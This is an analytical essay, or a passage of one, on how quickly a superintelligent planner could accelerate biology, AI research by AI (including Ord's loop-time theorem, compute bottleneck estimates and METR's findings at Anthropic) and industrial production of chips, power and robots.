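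The ninefold limit depends on setting the ordinary agent's b to 0.1, and nobody has measured b for human scientists. When Luuk set the ordinary agent's b to 0.009, the agent with b = 0.9 was about 55 times faster in the physical domain.

A bigger weakness is that the model fixes how long a test takes, so a smarter agent cannot invent a quicker one. Suppose the perfect chooser uses its first 100 units to develop an instrument that cuts every later test to 10. The remaining eight tests take 80 units, so it finishes in 180 instead of 902. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out, but points out that researchers would have to validate any new method by experiment. They would have to do so only once, though, and every test afterwards would be faster.

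The simulated agents also run one test at a time. Luuk replies that parallel tests don't shorten a sequence in which each test needs the previous result. Running tests in parallel would still help with tests that don't depend on each other, as it did in the puzzle with the ten tubes of blood.

### What Amodei's forecast would require

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years depends largely on better tools. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could seemingly have been made years earlier, and most don't depend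 on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is much more doubtful about 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. These views are consistent if the main limit is a fixed delay. The necessary rounds of experiments take time, but a planner with enough laboratories can run a great many experiments in parallel.

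Amodei attributes much of the delay in clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because small benefits take many patients to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the usual variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a drug four times as effective needs 25. If rentosertib's phase 3 trial could shrink by the same factor, from 320 patients to 20, the sites could enrol them all in less than two months.

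Drug trials also have to be large enough to reveal rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, doctors have to give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well it works. A superintelligence might predict some side effects from a drug's chemistry, but regulators would want evidence that its predictions were reliable.

McCarty supports Amodei's aim but thinks he says too little about the laboratory tools needed to achieve it. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells can take a week, partly because researchers have to wait for bacteria to grow. The usual species, *E. coli*, divides about every 20 minutes at best. A salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles every 9.4 minutes, so switching to it could save a day or two. Human cells divide only about once a day.

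Cheaper materials would allow more experiments. Encoding a protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300 at ten cents a letter. McCarty would like the price to fall a hundredfold, though it hasn't fallen since 2020. He also wants methods that record how a cell changes over time, because most current ones give only snapshots. Such data could help researchers build a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace some experiments. Biologists often can't even predict whether bacteria will make a working protein from a plant gene.

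Robots could take over much of the routine work, but laboratories are full of details that nobody thinks to record. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to find out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A better investigator might well have found the leak in a week, which means that much of the delay came from how people investigated the problem rather than from the speed of the cells.

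Amodei's tenfold acceleration seems more plausible for laboratory discoveries, where a round of testing takes days or weeks, than for approved treatments. At today's pace, a drug that entered trials at the start of his ten-year period would only just reach patients by the end. He assumes that trials will shrink to about a year per drug, which might be possible for many diseases if the drugs have large effects and recruitment is faster. He accepts that ageing is harder, because it takes decades and researchers would need quicker ways to tell whether a treatment was working.

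### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists already notice that AI speeds up some parts of research more than others. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Many also spent a lot of time checking AI output.

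A backlog grows when one stage speeds up and the next does not. A laboratory that has five promising ideas a month and can test four adds one to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of ideas to ten, the backlog grows by six a month because the laboratory can still test only four. The survey can't show how much of the growth happened this way, and a quarter of the scientists had the opposite experience.

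The present imbalance is partly due to how scientists use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and help with these tasks does not speed up physical steps such as growing cell cultures. An AI that designed experiments and ran laboratory robots would relieve different bottlenecks, so the study is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

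A longer list of ideas can still be useful if the laboratory can tell which are best. A laboratory that can test only four ideas can gain more by choosing the best four from ten than from five. Google's Co-Scientist uses AI agents to debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but DeBardeleben notes that experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how AI took two days to reach a hypothesis that a laboratory had spent most of a decade working out. A laboratory given that hypothesis at the start could have skipped years of false leads, but it would still have needed to do the experiments that confirmed it.

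## AI research carried out by AI

An AI company's experiments are computer programs, which AI can redesign, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to divide. AI research is also the one field where a good result improves the planner itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Its speed would depend largely on how long each round takes and how much it improves the AI.

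### From an idea to a new model

Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model would learn more if it were trained on simpler texts first. The researcher, or an AI, writes code to sort the texts. The team then trains some small models on sorted texts and others on unsorted ones, and compares how well they predict text outside their training data. If sorting helps, the company uses it to train its next large model. That training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. The company then evaluates the finished model and uses it to work on the next idea.

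Experiments and training runs have to wait for computing power, or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. AI systems that do research also need compute to think, and a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

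Faster coding speeds up research only up to a point. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies the logic of Amdahl's law: if half of the work is not coding and can't go faster, faster coding can at most double the output. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding was half of their work in 2024, the eightfold rise exceeds this limit, so either each line now needs less of the other work or AI has sped up the other work too. But lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

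### Ord's theorem

Many models of self-improvement use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's ability, t is time, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that this equation leaves out the loop time, because it treats every tiny improvement as if it helped the AI immediately.

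Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1 and improves at a yearly rate equal to the square of its ability. If it benefits from each improvement immediately, its ability reaches infinity after one year. If it has to finish a year-long loop before it benefits from its own work, its ability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and about 3.3 million after five. This growth is extremely fast, but the AI's ability remains finite at every date.

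Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive loops, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the amounts that they add to the AI's ability. Ability grows without bound in finite time if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

If the loop times add up to infinity, only a finite number of loops fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability never rises above a certain level, however many loops run. If the loop times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many loops fit into a finite time and raise ability past every level.

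Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years in total, after which the computers would be infinitely fast.

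Making each loop shorter than the last is not enough to produce unlimited growth in a finite time. If the loops last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, they eventually become as short as anyone likes, but their total has no limit. A million of them would take about 14 years, and infinitely many would take forever. No gain per loop, however large, can make up for this. If the loop times do have a finite total, adding the same small gain each time is enough.

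### The shortest possible loop

Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But a scaffold is a small part of the system, and an AI that rewrote nothing else would probably soon run out of improvements.

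Suppose that in Solomonoff's example each loop still doubles the AI's ability, but no loop can take less than three months. The first four loops take 3.75 years and make the AI 16 times as capable. After that, its ability doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. After ten years it has doubled 29 times, making the AI about 540 million times as capable as it was at the start. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI developers have recently made their algorithms 3 to 10 times more efficient each year.

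The growth rate depends heavily on the length of the shortest loop. If that were one month instead of three, growth would settle at 4,096-fold a year. For practical purposes, this matters more than whether growth could be infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth. He thinks ability would level off eventually, but warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

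The length of today's training runs is a poor guide to how short they could be. A run takes three months partly because the company has chosen to use that much compute. An AI that found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computation could finish in nine days, and it might update an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Training can't become instantaneous, though, because it consists of many small adjustments to the network, each starting from the result of the last, and signals take time to travel between chips.

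Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their loop times. Growth rates alone can mislead. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many models would predict a singularity, but the same pattern could continue forever without producing one.

### Eth and Davidson's case

Ideas also tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI might overcome this even with a fixed stock of chips. If AI researchers halve the compute a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, all of which can work on the next improvement.

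The outcome depends on r, defined here as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last and 29% less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last and twice as long. In general, each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

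Eth and Davidson thought that r could well be above 1. Each doubling would then take less time than the last, and the times would add up to a finite total. This would not satisfy Ord's theorem unless the loops also became shorter, because a single three-month loop could contain several doublings. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps shortening its own training runs, but did not suggest that it could do so indefinitely.

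Their argument is mainly about how much thinking can be done. Twice as many AI researchers with the same chips will have more ideas to test, but they may not be able to run twice as many experiments.

### Can thinking replace compute?

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0 the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. The higher σ is, the more easily one input replaces the other. In a standard formula, research effort is

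F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, human or AI, and γ sets the weight of compute. The table shows what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and compute stays the same, if both have equal weight and start at 1.

| σ | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 330 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour is added. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 2. For any σ below 1, an explosion would be possible only if new ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. The formula MacAskill and Moorhouse used for research in general sets σ to 1 and gives labour a larger weight.

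Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

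But models grew enormously over the same years, so an experiment close to the size of the newest model became more expensive even though each unit of compute became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of such experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It implies that a million extra AI researchers would add almost nothing without more compute.

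Both estimates are fragile. They rest on 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They admit that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress, though this would be expensive.

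The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio as fixed, but a better planner might raise it by working out which small experiments are reliable guides, in which case the bottleneck would depend partly on the planner's skill.

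However, some improvements may not show up in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If many of the best ideas work only in full-size models, even a superintelligence might have to test them at that scale, unless it understood training well enough to predict the result.

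### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. It used eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist attempts to mislead it. The AI under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one in every test, wrote the code and ran the experiments one at a time on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the AI's result was compared with the best human attempt.

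To reach the same result, the experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. For the leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is good evidence that a better planner can shorten the experimental part of the loop, because the chip and the programmer stayed the same. The trend can't continue forever, since even a perfect researcher would need to run something on the chip. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, doubled only about every 15 months, and its growth did not accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, clear feedback, and experiments on one chip can't show how well AI would choose experiments that need thousands of chips.

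### How fast the loop is running now

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

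In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this because METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away.

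A company can double its pace of AI progress without that progress continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it would keep accelerating if the company never added another chip or researcher. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In the past, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms took roughly a tripling of research effort. That efficiency gain would add about seven points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, a model seven points better would therefore have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% for each point.

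Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by 9%. In early 2025, studies found little or no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Claude had gained 16 points by the time Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. At 15% a point, they would have been about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, but also that the benefit of each extra point is rising. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may be closer to the 15% threshold.

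In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion would need progress in both ability and efficiency, meaning that AI does a growing share of research tasks and does them with less compute. If only efficiency improved, people would still slow down the tasks AI couldn't do, and if only ability improved, the same chips would be spread over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's calculations, progress in ability looked fast enough for an explosion, but progress in efficiency was close to the threshold. An explosion happened in 49% of simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

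Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs. The 49% is therefore an estimate of the chance that AI could supply enough thinking. If experiments turn out to be as hard to replace as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the chance of an explosion would be lower.

### Reed's isolated data centre

Reed, who thinks AI needs practice in the real economy, argues that even a very fast loop of AI improving AI would not produce an AI that is good at everything. An AI confined to a data centre could measure its progress only with tests, so it might improve on the tests without getting better at the work itself.

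Reed attributes the problem to a lack of records for most kinds of work. Programmers have put vast amounts of their actual work online as code, but the material on raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group is mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this material to teaching a chess engine with commentary instead of games. Learning a thousand times more from each example would not help a model in areas where no examples exist.

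Reed also doesn't think simulation would fill the gap. Simulated customers have only the preferences someone gave them, whereas people's preferences often become known only when they make actual choices, much as Hayek argued about planned economies. He illustrates this with the board game *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy that is useless about five minutes into the game.

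Dwarkesh Patel (2026) disagrees about the tests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says developers can use measures that reflect general intelligence, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He also points out that improvements in AI tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. Methods first used to train models on school mathematics now help in many other fields.

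Patel also funded a study of why training on text has improved since 2019. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs, which seems to support Reed. But the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial text. This work requires no expertise outside AI research, so an AI could probably do it from inside a data centre.

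One commenter on Reed's essay mentions grokking, in which a model that seemed only to be memorising its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. Broader abilities might appear just as suddenly after enough practice in a few fields, though nobody knows how much practice that would take.

An AI might also learn on the job, as new presidents do without having practised the role. Reed answers that researchers can't tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. Testing on unseen video games partly meets this objection, as long as the developers keep some games back for the final test. But games give a clear score within minutes, and an AI that learns quickly from clear scores may learn slowly from a negotiation where it never finds out what the other side would have accepted.

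Reed's board game can also support the other side. His strategy was a plan that didn't adjust to feedback, and good players win by adapting when their plans fail. The argument shows that an AI would need contact with the real world, but not how much. A very fast learner might learn in a week in a sales job what takes a person a year.

An AI company can also get real-world data for its models from customers who agree to share it or, as Reed suggests, by building its own factories and paying workers to wear cameras. He expects this to be slow and expensive.

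In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI could similarly improve rapidly at the narrow skills needed to make algorithms more efficient while the broader skills that matter to the economy lag behind. Ord adds that some measures of performance could go to infinity without the AI becoming very intelligent. For example, an AI that fails one in 100 tasks of a certain kind completes about 100 tasks between failures. If it never failed, that number would be infinite, but only for that kind of task.

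### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

The proofs of 2026 were a major reason for the change. Patel accepts that AI has been better at settling mathematical questions than at inventing new theories. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly care whether a method works. Much of the research is persistently trying combinations of known ideas, which AI did so well in mathematics. Patel cites a researcher who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

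He also points to changes inside the companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

AI research resembles mathematics more in finding ideas than in checking them. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but testing a new training method requires training a model with it, perhaps a large one. AI may therefore find promising methods as quickly as it found proofs, but still have to wait to learn which ones work.

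In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says the evidence is too weak for much confidence that AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. The feedback would have to continue until AI used those resources many orders of magnitude more efficiently. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI will probably automate all AI research in 2027.

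Erdil does expect AI to progress, and he predicts that in 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mostly about how far better software can take AI without more hardware. If Erdil is right, AI will keep needing new chips to improve, and the feedback loop in which AI improves AI will include the time it takes to build them.

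## Chip factories, power plants and robots

To make and run more chips, a planner needs factories, manufacturing equipment and electricity. Engineers already know how to produce all of these, so a planner that only wants more of them has little left to discover. It still faces long waits for them in 2026.

| Item | Typical time in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Chip factory | 2 to 4 years from groundbreaking to production |
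| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | more than a year from order to delivery |
| Large gas turbine | about 5 years from order to delivery |
| Large transformer | 2.5 to 4 years from order to delivery |
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years to build |

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its factory for simpler chips in Kumamoto, Japan, took less time. Crews worked around the clock, and the factory went from groundbreaking to production in about two years and eight months.

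Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 of its standard model in 2026 and to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that this would still not meet demand.

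Gas turbines have the longest waits. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) puts delivery times at five years. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the American manufacturer GE Vernova is already taking reservations for 2031 and that its backlog grew by 16 gigawatts in one quarter.

Transformers change the voltage of electricity between power stations, the grid and its users. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey in which American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. By May 2026, waits for high-capacity units had reached up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

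### Waiting in a queue

Much of the wait for one of ASML's EUV machines passes before work on the order starts. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, customers wait more than a year, but ASML used to take about 22 weeks to build and test a machine and is cutting this to 15 or 16.

The time needed to clear a backlog is roughly its size divided by yearly output. GE Vernova has been expanding its factories to make about 20 gigawatts of turbines a year. At that rate, a backlog of 116 gigawatts would take almost six years to clear. At 40 gigawatts a year, it would take less than three, even if each turbine took just as long to build.

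A single customer can also jump the queue for turbines. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay a premium for faster delivery. That helps an AI company that wants one data centre sooner, but another customer then gets a turbine later. A planner trying to speed up the whole economy would have to increase the number of turbines.

Buyers may cause some of the delay. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage. He said he can deliver a standard large transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, and he blamed utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. He has a commercial reason to say so, and POWER found his claim hard to check. If he is right, a planner could save a year or more by searching more widely for suppliers.

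### AI projects that had to wait

Power shortages and slow construction delayed several AI projects in 2025. That autumn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked enough buildings with power. In Santa Clara, California, two new data centres stood empty while the local utility upgraded its grid, work it expected to finish in 2028. At a site intended for OpenAI in Denton, Texas, rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the project by about two months.

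In a study of connection times, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that grid limits could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity that companies plan to build by 2030. Chips became a tighter limit in 2026. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA describes a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

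Developers have found sources of electricity other than the grid. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* describes companies mounting old airliner engines on trailers to generate electricity, though these engines are running out too. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI used mobile turbines to help power a Memphis data centre with 100,000 AI chips, which it had installed in a former appliance factory in 122 days.

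Such methods may not work for everyone. The IEA calculates that a data centre with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, says developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6.

### How far chips could improve

Today's shortages are a poor guide to how much computing is physically possible. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, estimates the upper limit. It distinguishes three loops in which AI could help to improve AI, by writing better AI software, designing better chips, or running the factories and robots that make more chips.

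They measure each in effective compute, which counts a program that needs half as much computation as equivalent to twice as many chips.

| Source of growth | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10 trillion times |
| Better chips, current technology | about 200 times |
| Better chips, near the limit for ordinary computing | about 1 million times |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 100,000 times |
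| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further billion times |

The software estimate is the least certain, because it rests on guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain. The estimate for chips comes from a physical limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. A basic arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so they could become about three million times more efficient. Davidson and colleagues round this down to a million. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit.

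Their estimate for the number of chips assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now. Together, these increases would power 300,000 times as many chips of today's efficiency. But 3,000 times today's energy use is more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. People would probably object long before solar panels covered that much of the planet.

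How long it would take to reach this ceiling depends on how fast chip production grows. If production grew by 30% a year, the rate at which ASML plans to expand in 2027, a 300,000-fold increase would take 48 years. If it doubled every year, the increase would take 18 years. Davidson and colleagues set aside regulation and other human constraints, and call their work a rough research note.

### Factories that build factories

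In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that physical production could also speed up its own growth, with robots building factories that make more robots. They expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the whole system could copy itself about once a year. Much later, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks.

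*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) contains the most detailed calculation of the yearly doubling. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can therefore control robots, but that nobody invents any other technology. He then applies Leontief's input-output analysis, which Gosplan also tried, to American government tables covering 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

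A simplified version has only one kind of factory. Suppose factories worth $100 million produce machinery and materials worth $150 million a year. They use up $70 million of this as inputs, and another $10 million replaces worn-out equipment. That leaves $70 million to build more factories, so the stock of factories grows at a rate of 70% a year. If every new factory starts work immediately and helps to build others, the stock doubles in (ln 2)/0.7 years, or about 12 months.

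Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to work in them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Robots would remove this limit if they were cheap enough. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces labour costing $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

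Binder finds that the automated economy would double about every year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Starting from 1 unit of output, yearly doubling gives 32 units after five years and 1,024 after ten. Doubling every 20 months gives 8 units after five years and 64 after ten, so the ten-year outputs differ by a factor of 16.

Growth would be slower at first, because there are hardly any robots yet and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

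### What construction delays do to growth

Yearly doubling may still be possible if a chip factory takes three years to build, because companies in a growing economy can start building before they need the capacity. But fewer factories open each year than if construction were instant, because they were funded when the economy was smaller.

In the one-factory example, let r be the rate at which factories could grow without delay, L the construction time in years, and g the actual growth rate. If builders pay for each factory at the start, the economy that paid for today's new factories was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so

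g = re^(−gL)

With r at 0.7, a construction time of one year increases the doubling time from 12 months to about 19. Two years increases it to 24 months, and four years to 33. So even if everything took as long to build as a slow chip factory, the economy would double in less than three years. Binder included construction delays in his calculation and still found a doubling time well under two years.

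Another weakness of his tables is that they show how much an industry used on average in 2017, when it was growing slowly. A mine or port that had to double in a year might need far more. Binder points out that Leontief used such tables in 1945 to predict America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That supports the method for an economy changing at an ordinary pace, but nobody has been able to test it on one that doubles every year.

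### The scarcest input

Many economists expect AI to speed up growth much less, because production depends on many tasks and the slowest ones hold back the rest. A builder with unlimited bricks and one electrician can finish only as many houses as the electrician can wire. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the slowest tasks weak links.

Suppose machines take over tasks that account for a share s of all spending and perform them in unlimited amounts at no cost. If nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

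(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, meaning that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If s is one third, their estimate for all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, output rises by less than a fifth. At a σ of 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

The formula leaves displaced workers idle, but Binder considers what happens if they move to tasks that still need people. If people are still needed for one task in 20 and everyone switches to it, 20 times as many people will be doing it, so production can grow about twentyfold before it runs short of workers. Retraining would take time, and an accountant may never become a good electrician, but the formula probably understates the gain in production over a few years.

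Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, this time letting workers move. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then heads towards infinity around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. (The paper is a preliminary draft, and its history of automation relies on estimates that the economists obtained from ChatGPT.)

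These simulations and Binder's calculation differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from what human inventors achieved, while Binder starts from an AI that can already do the work. A superintelligence able to operate robots would be much closer to Binder's assumption. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links, but expects the time this takes to delay the large gains.

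Binder's tables are stricter than the economists' model in one way, because they assume fixed recipes, so extra steel cannot make up for a shortage of copper. His modeled economy still doubles every year because it can produce more of every input. The weak-link objection therefore holds only if some essential input cannot grow quickly, such as skilled people or a machine that only one company knows how to make.

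### Human workers, wartime factories and duckweed

Without robots, a superintelligence could start by directing people. Someone with a camera and an earpiece could install a transformer under expert instruction, so the shortage of experienced electricians would matter less. Davidson and Hadshar suggest this would raise output tenfold, but nobody has tested it. Better instructions do not make a person lift or walk much faster, so most of the gain would have to come from better machines, better organisation and fewer mistakes.

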